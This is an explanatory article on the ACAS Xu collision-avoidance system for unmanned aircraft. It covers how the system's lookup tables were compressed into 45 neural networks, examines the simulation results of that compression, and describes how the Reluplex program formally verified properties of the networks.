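# The ACAS Xu neural networks: verification research and the collision-avoidance standard that kept lookup tables

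## How ACAS Xu chooses an avoidance manoeuvre, and why its tables were large

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored since 2009 to replace the equipment airliners carry today. Once a second, the system estimates where a nearby aircraft is and how it is moving, looks up that situation in a very large table, and issues the manoeuvre with the best score. In 2016 a group from Stanford University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory showed that a neural network could reproduce an early version of the table, closely but not exactly, in about a thousandth of the memory. The 45 small networks that grew out of this work became the best-known test problem for programs that prove properties of neural networks, but the published standard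 for ACAS Xu kept the tables.

### From rules to tables

Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have both failed. The US Congress made it compulsory after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and at least 25,000 aircraft now have it, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their range, bearing and altitude from the replies, and gives the crew two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory helps them find the other aircraft by eye, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

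The program chooses a resolution advisory by following a long series of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steps. The program extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the time to closest approach and the miss distance fall below certain thresholds. If they do, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical room. It then issues the gentlest advisory in that direction that still leaves enough room. Many other rules handle sensor noise and determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory.

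Such rules are hard to change because altering one can shift the collision risk and the rate of unnecessary alerts in ways that are difficult to predict. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS II, and TCAS II failed to reverse the other crew's advisory. Proving the fix to the logic safe and getting regulators to approve it took nearly 15 years, according to Aerospace America's *Examining the aerospace industry's next-generation software*.

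ACAS X replaces most of the rules with numbers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a logic that keeps its complexity in a numeric table, so developers can revise the system by generating a new table and loading it onto the aircraft without changing the code. ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, issues the same vertical advisories as TCAS II and received approval for European airspace in March 2025. The European equipment rule on EUR-Lex now accepts either system on large aeroplanes, and it exempts unmanned aircraft.

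Many unmanned aircraft cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so ACAS Xu asks for lower vertical rates and adds left and right turns. TCAS II does not advise turns because, as EUROCONTROL explains, older surveillance could not track aircraft accurately enough horizontally. ACAS Xu can use the satellite-derived positions that aircraft now broadcast. The logic for turns, called the horizontal logic, has its own table, which the neural networks copied.

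### How an encounter becomes a set of scores

The scores come from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices made under uncertainty. The developers list the states an encounter can be in and the actions available to the system in each state. For each pair of state and action, they give the probability of every possible next state and a reward or penalty for the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a toy three-state process, in which taking action A in state 2 leads to state 1 with a probability of 60% and back to state 2 with a probability of 40%.

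In collision avoidance, the actions are the advisories. A near mid-air collision (NMAC), usually defined as a pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, carries a large penalty, and an alert carries a small one. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports example weights from an FAA contractor's talk on the vertical logic: −1 for an NMAC, −0.01 for an alert, and a reward of 0.0001 for "clear of conflict". With those weights, and ignoring the small reward, a single alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. A designer who wants fewer nuisance alerts can increase the alert penalty and recompute the table.

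Dynamic programming is the method that turns this description into scores. It works backwards. In the vertical case the computation begins with the states at the moment of potential collision, where the cost is already clear: very high if the aircraft are at the same height, zero if they are well apart. It then steps back one second and scores each action in each earlier state by the rule

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

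where r is the immediate reward (negative for a cost), p is the probability that action a taken in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that one second before closest approach the aircraft has a 30% chance of an NMAC if it carries on and a 5% chance if it climbs. Carrying on scores about −0.30. Climbing scores −0.01 − 0.05 = −0.06 and wins. Once every state in that second has its scores, the computation moves back another second and uses them in turn. The possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe, by the developers' reckoning, yet the vertical table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, because the method solves each state once and never lists the trajectories.

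The scores are calculated from the probabilities and costs that the developers specified, rather than learned by trial and error in real or simulated encounters. The developers then use simulation to test the table and adjust the model or the costs. A table can therefore be optimal for its model and still do poorly in situations the model leaves out. In the 2012 tests, the vertical prototype issued 40% fewer alerts overall than TCAS II, but 38% more during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, which the developers had not modelled.

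### From a measured state to an advisory

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) uses seven variables to define a state in the horizontal logic. The unmanned aircraft that carries the system is the "ownship" and the other aircraft is the "intruder".

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder |
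| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above, and τ accounts for height. The previous advisory is included to make reversals rarer. After a right turn, for example, the scores favour further right turns. The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

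An encounter with invented numbers shows how the lookup works. The ownship flies at 310 ft/s. Its sensors detect an intruder 9,870 ft away, 20 degrees left of the nose, on a crossing course at 480 ft/s. The two aircraft are at the same height, so vertical separation is already lost and τ is 0. The previous advisory was clear of conflict. These measurements will almost never match a grid point in the table exactly, so the system uses the nearest one, perhaps at 10,000 ft with speeds of 300 and 500 ft/s. That point stores five scores: −0.80 for clear of conflict, −0.55 for weak left, −0.62 for strong left, −0.31 for weak right and −0.12 for strong right. Strong right has the highest score, so the ownship turns right at 3 degrees per second. A second later, the geometry has changed and the previous advisory is now strong right, so the next lookup uses a different part of the table.

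Rounding to the nearest grid point can give two states a foot apart different scores, and sometimes different advisories, if they fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two grid points.

Two features of the real system make it necessary to keep all five scores at each grid point and not just the name of the winner. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu works with several weighted samples of where the aircraft might be and issues the advisory with the best weighted total,

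a* = the advisory a that maximises Σ b(sᵢ) · Q(sᵢ, a), where b(sᵢ) is the weight of sample sᵢ,

which need not be the best advisory at any single sample. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the first paper on the networks, gave this as the reason for reproducing the scores as well as the decisions. With several intruders, the system looks up scores for each intruder separately and then either considers only the worst-case intruder or adds the scores up, so that if one intruder calls for a strong right turn and another for a strong left, the totals can still single out a compromise where the two winning advisories would only contradict each other.

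Publications differ on the sign of the scores, but the logic is the same. Julian and colleagues treat them as rewards, so the system chooses the manoeuvre with the highest score. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes tables of expected costs, so the system chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest cost.

### Why the tables were large

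The number of states in a table is the product of the number of values each variable can take. In the tables that Boniol and colleagues used, which they describe as certified, the distance takes 41 values, each of the two angles 39, each of the two speeds 12 and τ 10. That makes about 90 million states for each of the five possible previous advisories. Without the two speeds, the count would shrink by a factor of 144. The vertical logic has only five variables, and its 2012 table fitted into about 300 MB.

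For the early horizontal logic, dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers then downsampled it, removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly and a coarser grid would do little harm. This cut the size by a factor of 180. The result was the prototype table that the networks later approximated, with 120 million states and five scores for each, or 600 million numbers. At the usual four bytes per number, this is 2.4 GB, consistent with the "over 2GB" that Julian and colleagues report.

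Two gigabytes is small for a modern computer, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a version that would run on avionics already in service. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough, though they say no formal limit exists. By that estimate, the table was about twenty times too big. Storing each number in two bytes, which earlier work on ACAS Xa had found harmless, would have achieved only a small part of the reduction needed. Ordinary file compression would not have helped either, because the system needs the whole table in working memory to handle several intruders and would have to unpack it first.

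### Networks, proofs and loops

The alternative was to store a formula that computes the scores. A neural network is such a formula, built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by stored weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the ACAS Xu networks that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the scores in the table. The aircraft then needs to store only the weights.

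Unlike a table, a network has no finite list of entries to inspect, because it accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, including those between the grid points. Even a simulation of millions of encounters tests only some of these combinations. Formal verification checks one property at a time, where a property is a precise statement about the network's outputs for every input in a given region. For example, a property might state that the network always issues an alert when an intruder is close. A verification program either proves that the property holds throughout the region or finds an input that violates it.

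A property of that kind concerns a single decision, so its analysis is open-loop. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the ownship's movement and so changes the state for the next lookup. A network could satisfy every existing single-decision property and still steer the aircraft into an NMAC over half a minute. Closed-loop analysis covers the whole sequence, including how both aircraft move.

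Papers use the name "ACAS Xu" for several things, and a proof about one does not apply to the others.

| Object | What it is | Form and size |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype table | Early, downsampled horizontal table; the model for the networks | 120 million states, over 2 GB |
| Prototype networks | Publicly released networks trained on a prototype table; the verification benchmark | 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLU units |
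| Tables of the published standard | Decision tables of DO-386/ED-275, issued in December 2020 by the standards bodies RTCA (US) and EUROCAE (Europe) | For horizontal tables they call certified, Boniol and colleagues give five of about 90 million states and 944 MB each |
| HCAS and VCAS | Simplified open-source horizontal (HCAS) and vertical (VCAS) systems, modelled on early ACAS X prototypes | Tables and networks for research |

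## Compressing the table into neural networks, 2016 to 2018

The prototype table's 600 million scores take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each. The network that Julian and colleagues trained to imitate it in 2016 has about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB at the same precision, a thousandth of the table's size. The team first set the number of parameters so that the network would fit into a few megabytes, then looked for the arrangement of layers that learned the table best. They also tried several other ways of shrinking the table, but each either left it too large or changed too many of its decisions.

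### Why folding and decision trees fell short

The 2016 paper pairs the network with origami compression, which looks for repeated parts of the table. The method cuts the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous and current advisory. It subtracts an offset table, which holds the lowest score across all values of τ, from each smaller table and compares the remainders. Where two remainders are nearly the same, it stores one and uses it for both. It also looks for mirror images, because a left turn away from an intruder on the right should score about the same as a right turn away from an intruder on the left.

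The saving depends on how strict the comparison is. A strict tolerance left 15 distinct remainders, and the compressed table was 812.6 MB and changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states. The loosest tolerance merged all the remainders into one and reduced the table to 172.7 MB, but changed the best advisory in 11.61% of states. In simulation, that version alerted more often than the original table and reversed its advisories 59% more often.

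Even 172.7 MB was above the 120 MB that the team thought older avionics could hold. A looser tolerance would not have helped, because the offset tables alone exceeded 120 MB. The four sizes in the paper fit a formula of 45.7 MB per remainder plus a fixed 127 MB, which is about what the 25 offset tables need at two bytes per number.

By 2018 Julian and colleagues had also tried standard statistical methods, including linear regression, which predicts each score as a weighted sum of the seven variables. Its typical error was 17.9, about equal to the standard deviation of the scores, so it did little better than always guessing the average.

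Decision trees did better. A tree tests one variable at a time, such as whether the distance is below some threshold, and ends in leaves that each store the average scores of the states that reach them. Finer distinctions need more leaves, which take up more memory. Trees of up to 100 MB had a typical error above 3.0, and their advisory differed from the table's in over 6% of states. Only the largest trees the team tried matched the network's accuracy, and they were more than 40 times its size.

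### The asymmetric loss

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the targets. The usual loss for predicting numbers, mean squared error, works badly here because the system issues whichever advisory scores best, and in many states the top two scores are almost equal.

In an invented example, the table scores a strong right turn at −12.0 and a weak right turn at −12.4. A network that outputs −12.3 and −12.1 is off by only 0.3 on each, but it ranks the weak turn higher. A network that outputs −11.7 and −12.7 has the same squared error but still ranks the strong turn higher.

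One alternative was to train the network only to name the winning advisory, as image classifiers are trained to name the object in a picture. That would have thrown away the scores, which the system needs when it weighs up several possible positions of the intruder. Julian and colleagues therefore kept the squared error and made it asymmetric. For an error of size e, the penalty is

- e² if the error favours the table's choice, that is, if the winner's score is too high or a loser's score is too low;
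- k·e² if the network scores a losing advisory too high;
- 4k·e² if the network scores the winning advisory too low,

where k is a fixed factor greater than 1. The extra factor of four makes up for each state having four losers and only one winner. In the example, the network that switched to the weak turn has a total penalty of 5k × 0.09, and the one that kept the strong turn has a penalty of 2 × 0.09.

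In states where the table calls for a turn, a network trained with the asymmetric loss chose the same turn 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% for a network trained with plain squared error.

The asymmetric loss protects only the best advisory, however. The network's best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states, but the top two advisories differed in 23.83%, compared with 7.33% for the strictest origami table. The second-best advisory can matter when the system adds up scores over several position samples or several intruders, and it also mattered when the team tried to tune the finished networks.

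### One network becomes 45

The single network had six hidden layers and took four days to train on four graphics processors. Its typical error was 0.923, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. The team then tested the table and the network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise.

| | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal | Relative runtime |
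|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype table | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% | 1× |
| Single network | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% | 50× |

Julian and colleagues attribute the network's advantage over the table it copied to how it handles measurements between grid points. The table rounds to the nearest grid point, which makes the edges of its alerting regions jagged. The network computes a score for the exact measurement, so its edges are smooth. In some encounters it therefore alerts a little earlier, which can give the ownship enough time to get clear. In one simulated encounter from the 2018 paper, the network alerted seven seconds before the table did and avoided an NMAC that the table did not. The 2016 paper cautions that the lower alert rate might not hold in ordinary traffic, because the encounters concentrated on near misses.

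Runtime was a more immediate problem. One pass through the network took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, and older avionics are slower. The system has to complete hundreds of passes in the second between advisories, because it scores several position samples for each of up to 30 intruders and looks ahead to work out how long an advisory should last.

The team first tried pruning, which deletes the connections with the smallest weights and retrains the rest. In image recognition, researchers had removed 90% of a network's connections without harm. In the team's tests, removing 60% doubled both the typical error and the share of changed advisories. A network with scattered gaps also needs extra bookkeeping to run, so pruning could not have recovered close to a factor of 50.

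Julian and colleagues succeeded by dividing the table. They split the training data by the time to loss of vertical separation, τ, which takes nine values, and by the previous advisory, which takes five, then trained a separate small network on each of the 45 combinations. Each network needs only five inputs, because τ and the previous advisory determine which network to use. Together the 45 networks take up about as much memory as the single large one, but the system runs only one for each state, and each is about 50 times smaller than the large network. Looking up an advisory became 3% faster than with the table. Training also became faster, taking about two hours per network, or a day for the full set.

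Around the same time, the team changed the table. With the earlier version, the system too often declared an encounter clear of conflict and then alerted again, which the developers call a split advisory. The team updated the scores to make this rarer and trained the 45 networks on the new table, so the results for the single network and the 45 networks refer to different tables.

### Two repairs

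The first set of 45 networks was less safe than the table it copied. In 10 million simulated encounters, it had 1.846 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 10,000, 25% more than the table's 1.472. It also reversed its advisories 76% more often. The team traced the problem to two features of the training data.

One was a sharp jump in the scores. If the system has already issued a turn, and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if both flew straight on, the table adds a large penalty to clear of conflict. This keeps the system from ending an alert while the danger remains. Other penalties in the table fade out gradually, because dynamic programming passes them back to neighbouring states. This one does not spread, because once the system issues clear of conflict, the previous advisory is clear of conflict and the penalty no longer applies. This leaves a band of states with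 scores of −15 or lower next to states with scores near zero. A network computes a continuous function, so it must use much of its capacity to approximate this jump, which makes it less accurate elsewhere.

The remedy was to leave the penalty out of the training data and add it back to the network's output. This is possible because a few lines of geometry determine where the penalty applies. With the intruder's relative position x = ρ cos θ, y = ρ sin θ and its relative velocity u = v_int cos ψ − v_own, w = v_int sin ψ, the time to closest approach and the distance at that moment are

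t = −(xu + yw) / (u² + w²) and d = √((x + tu)² + (y + tw)²).

If an ownship flies at 600 ft/s and an intruder 10,000 ft straight ahead crosses its path at right angles at 200 ft/s, the two are closest after 15 seconds, at about 3,160 ft, so the penalty applies. Without the abrupt change in the scores, the networks fitted the remaining scores better everywhere, including at close range.

The other problem involved online costs, which are adjustments the system makes to the scores after looking them up. They let designers tune the system's behaviour without recomputing the table. One adjustment lowers the scores for "clear of conflict" and the weak turns when the previous advisory was a strong turn, again to stop alerts from ending too soon. The adjustments worked with the table but had much less effect on the networks.

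The asymmetric loss caused this by rewarding a network for exaggerating the gap between the best-scoring advisory and the others, which made online costs less likely to change the choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the table scores clear of conflict at −10 and a strong right turn at −11. An online cost of 2 lowers clear of conflict to −12, so the strong right turn now has the higher score. A network might have learned −9.5 and −12.5 for the same state. The same cost lowers clear of conflict only to −11.5, so it still has the higher score and the alert ends early.

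To fix this, Julian and colleagues first applied the online costs to the table, found which advisory then scored best, and set the loss to keep that advisory ranked first. The networks still learned the table's scores without the online costs, but any exaggeration now favoured the advisory that the complete system would issue.

### Does the final version outperform the table?

The results for 10 million encounters show the effect of each repair.

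| | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alert | Reversal | Split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.0% |
| After removing the penalty | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.5% |
| After also training with online costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.0% |

Julian and colleagues conclude that the final version outperforms the table on every measure except reversals. Their results support this for alerts and split advisories, but the difference in NMACs, which matter most, is tiny. In 10 million encounters, the rates correspond to about 1,472 NMACs for the table and 1,451 for the networks.

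Chance alone produces differences of that size. If the encounters are independent and all count equally, the standard deviation of the number of NMACs in a run is roughly the square root of that number, here about 38. The difference between two such numbers has a standard deviation of √(1,472 + 1,451), or about 54. The observed difference of 21 is only 0.4 standard deviations, so the table could easily have had fewer NMACs than the network in a new set of encounters.

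Those assumptions are not quite right, and they could make the uncertainty look either too small or too large. The 2016 simulations weighted each encounter by its likelihood. If the larger set was weighted too, a few heavily weighted encounters could dominate the result, and the real uncertainty would be greater. However, the table and the networks were tested on the same encounters, which cancels some of the chance variation. Even then, a difference of 21 would pass the usual 95% test only if no more than about 115 encounters ended in an NMAC for one system but not the other. The paper does not give the number of such encounters.

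The first version had 374 more NMACs than the table, which is 6.5 standard deviations by the same calculation, so it was less safe and the repairs did help. The single network's apparent advantage in the earlier test was about 191 NMACs against 232, a difference of two standard deviations, which is borderline even before allowing for weights.

The simulations therefore support the claim that the final networks are about as safe as the table in encounters of this kind, but not that they are safer. The networks' true NMAC rate is probably between 9% below and 6% above the table's. The networks alert slightly less, split fewer advisories and reverse 16% more often. The abstract of the 2018 paper says that the network improves safety, but the conclusion says only that the compressed versions perform as well as the original.

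### Which networks were released

The 45 networks that other researchers went on to study come from this project, but they differ slightly from those in the 2018 paper, with 50 units per layer instead of 45. Katz, Barrett and colleagues put them online with the code for their 2017 paper *Reluplex*, which describes a program for proving properties of neural networks.

The 45 is probably not a misprint. Six layers of 45 units, with five inputs and five outputs, have 10,850 parameters, close to the paper's "approximately 11000", while six layers of 50 have 13,305. It seems more likely that the team trained several sets of networks and released one of them. The file names also suggest this. *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a guide from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, cites one called "ACASXU_run2a_5_9_batch_2000" in a repository dated May 2017.

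Neither paper states whether the released networks include one repair, both or neither. Katz and colleagues mention the split into 45 networks but not the repairs. They also report that one network disagreed with the table and that they planned to fix the disagreement by retraining. It is therefore unclear whether any of the NMAC rates above apply to the released networks.

Outsiders cannot settle the question by comparing the networks with the table, because the training data are not available. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) uses a common workaround, feeding random inputs to the original network and treating its scores as the correct answers. This can check whether a modified network still behaves like the original, but not whether the original was a good copy of the table.

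Boniol and colleagues compared five of the released networks with a set of lookup tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of states where the tables' advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of states where it was a turn. Boniol and colleagues take this as evidence that networks are weakest where safety depends on them most. But their tables are larger than the prototype table and are not the ones the networks learned from, so some of the disagreement may come from changes the developers made to the logic after the prototype. The 90–94% agreement on turns between the single network and its own table is a fairer measure of the effect of compression alone, but no such figure exists for the released set.

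Anyone using the released networks also has to check how to read the scores and which τ values apply. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) specifies that the advisory with the lowest score is the one chosen, whereas the 2018 paper uses the highest. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists τ values of 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, while MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* has 40 in place of 50.

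### The question of certification

The networks avoided the need to certify new hardware, but they raised a certification problem of their own. In 2016 Julian and colleagues acknowledged "significant certification concerns" but deferred them. Two years later they wrote that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, so they looked to formal proofs, and to Reluplex in particular. "The use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics is unprecedented," they wrote, and they suggested only that future work with Reluplex might provide a way to certify such a network.

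## Reluplex: proving properties of the 45 networks

Reluplex is the verification program that Julian and colleagues hoped might help certify a network. Katz and colleagues wrote it at Stanford University and tried it on all 45 prototype networks. Two of its five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the networks. Earlier tools of this kind could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, while each prototype network has 300 units in six layers.

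The team wrote ten properties. They checked some on many networks and others on just one, for a total of 171 combinations of network and property. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a violation in 36 and timed out in five.

### Turning a network into constraints

To prove a property, the user gives Reluplex a query that describes a violation of it. For example, if the property is that the network never issues "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, the query describes an input with an intruder close ahead for which "clear of conflict" has the best score. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds.

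Most of the query is linear. The input region is defined by upper and lower limits on the five inputs. The condition that "clear of conflict" has the best score becomes four inequalities, each comparing its score with that of another advisory. The weighted sums inside the network are linear equations because the weights are fixed once training ends.

The ReLU function is the only nonlinear part of the network. Reluplex represents each ReLU unit by two variables, b for the weighted sum entering the unit and f for its output, and adds the condition f = max(0, b). A prototype network has 300 such pairs.

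The obvious way to handle a pair is to split it into two linear cases. Either the unit is active, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or it is inactive, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Once every unit has a fixed state, the standard simplex algorithm can solve the resulting problem. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

General-purpose solvers ran into this problem when Katz and colleagues tested five of them on two of the networks. They gave each solver eight simple queries, all of which had solutions, and a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

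### Repairing before splitting

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, which keeps a current value for every variable and a set of equations that express some variables, called basic, in terms of the others. The values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside the variables' limits, and the algorithm corrects them with two operations. An update changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A pivot rearranges an equation to swap a basic variable with a non-basic one, so that an update can change the formerly basic variable directly. If a basic variable is outside its limits and no variable in its equation can change in the direction needed without leaving its own limits, the linear problem has no solution.

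Reluplex also lets pairs violate the ReLU constraint temporarily. It first brings all variables within their limits. Then it picks a pair where f differs from max(0, b) and changes one of the two to match the other, pivoting first if both are basic. This may push another variable outside its limits, in which case the simplex repairs start again. Reluplex splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after trying to repair the same pair five times, a threshold the team chose by experiment.

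Many units never need a split because the limits on their inputs already show whether they are active. If a unit's input is 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, then the input is at least 1 and the unit is always active. Reluplex recalculates such limits after every pivot, and each split tightens them further. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units fixed the state of all the others.

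Tighter limits can also show that the current combination of cases is impossible. This happens when a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, and Reluplex then goes back to an earlier split. It can sometimes go back several splits at once. For example, if a contradiction found after eight nested splits already follows from the first five, Reluplex doesn't need to try the other cases of the sixth, seventh and eighth.

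Katz and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, these rules never give a wrong answer and that there is always some order of applying them that reaches an answer.

### A network with two units

The paper's worked example has one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂.

The output is the absolute value of x. The paper describes the output as identical to the input, which is true for the example's non-negative inputs. The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

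Reluplex introduces three helper variables, a₁ = b₁ − x, a₂ = b₂ + x and a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂, and requires each to be zero. It starts with every variable at zero, which satisfies every constraint except the lower limit on y.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
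| Pivot a₃ with f₁, reset a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Update b₁ to match f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, reset a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the solution, and Reluplex reached it without a split.

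A small change to the query makes a split necessary. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and require an output between 1.5 and 2. No input produces such an output, because the absolute value of x is at most 1, but the linear constraints alone do not rule it out. For example, x = 0 with f₁ = f₂ = 0.75 satisfies all of them. Repairing one ReLU pair always breaks another constraint, so Reluplex eventually splits the first unit. If the unit is active, x is at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0, f₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, f₁ is 0 and y equals f₂, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT.

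### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also show that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can test a clause, because

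1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 if any of the three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. Its output can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so a program that could quickly answer this question for any network could quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

The result concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network can still be easy to verify. For the first of the ten properties, Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. The deepest chain of nested splits for any property was 69, out of a possible 300. But success on some networks does not guarantee an answer on others, and Reluplex timed out on one property, which the team tried on only one network.

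### The ten properties

In the released networks, the advisory with the lowest score wins, so "the score for clear of conflict is not minimal" means that the system issues an alert. If the highest score won, the same property would mean only that clear of conflict is not the worst choice. Katz and colleagues, like MathWorks, give the sixth value of τ as 40 seconds, not 50.

The table below converts the paper's angles to degrees. "Oncoming" means the intruder's heading is almost exactly opposite to the ownship's. The times are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

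| | Encounter | Required output | Concerns | Networks | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 ft away; ownship at 1,145 ft/s or more, intruder at 60 ft/s or less | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | Score | 45 | Holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 h |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | Score | 36 (all with a previous alert) | Holds on 1, violated on 35 | 23 h |
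| 3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft away, within 3.4° of straight ahead, oncoming; both aircraft at 960 ft/s or more (ownship at least 980) | Not clear of conflict | Advisory | 42 | Holds on all | 7.8 h |
| 4 | Same position, but intruder flying the same way at 700–800 ft/s; ownship at 1,000 ft/s or more | Not clear of conflict | Advisory | 42 | Holds on all | 3.5 h |
| 5 | Intruder 250–400 ft away, 11–23° to the left, oncoming; both at 400 ft/s or less | Strong right | Advisory | 1 (previous advisory clear of conflict, τ = 0) | Holds | 5.4 h |
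| 6 | Intruder 12,000–62,000 ft away, at least 40° off the nose, oncoming | Clear of conflict | Advisory | 1 (clear of conflict, τ = 0) | Holds | 50 h |
| 7 | Any position, heading and speed, with large vertical separation | No strong turn | Advisory | 1 (clear of conflict, τ = 100) | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Intruder behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading; both at 600 ft/s or more | Clear of conflict or weak left | Advisory | 1 (weak left, τ = 100) | Violated | 11 h |
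| 9 | Intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, 8–23° to the right, oncoming; both at 150 ft/s or less | Strong left | Advisory | 1 (weak right, τ = 5) | Holds | 28 h |
| 10 | Intruder 36,000–60,760 ft away, at least 40° to the left, oncoming; ownship at 900 ft/s or more, intruder at 600 or more | Clear of conflict | Advisory | 1 (strong left, τ = 20) | Holds | 5.5 h |

Properties 3 and 4 do not cover the three networks for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of 60 seconds or more, where the aircraft have plenty of time before they reach the same height. The completed checks took just over ten days of computing in total, and later programs are far faster.

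Properties 2 and 8 were violated for different reasons. Property 2 failed on 35 of its 36 networks because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after an alert they may still prefer a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant the property was stricter than what they wanted from the system. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, a disagreement with the lookup table that the team planned to remove by retraining. Simulations had already shown the disagreement, and Reluplex confirmed it with an exact input.

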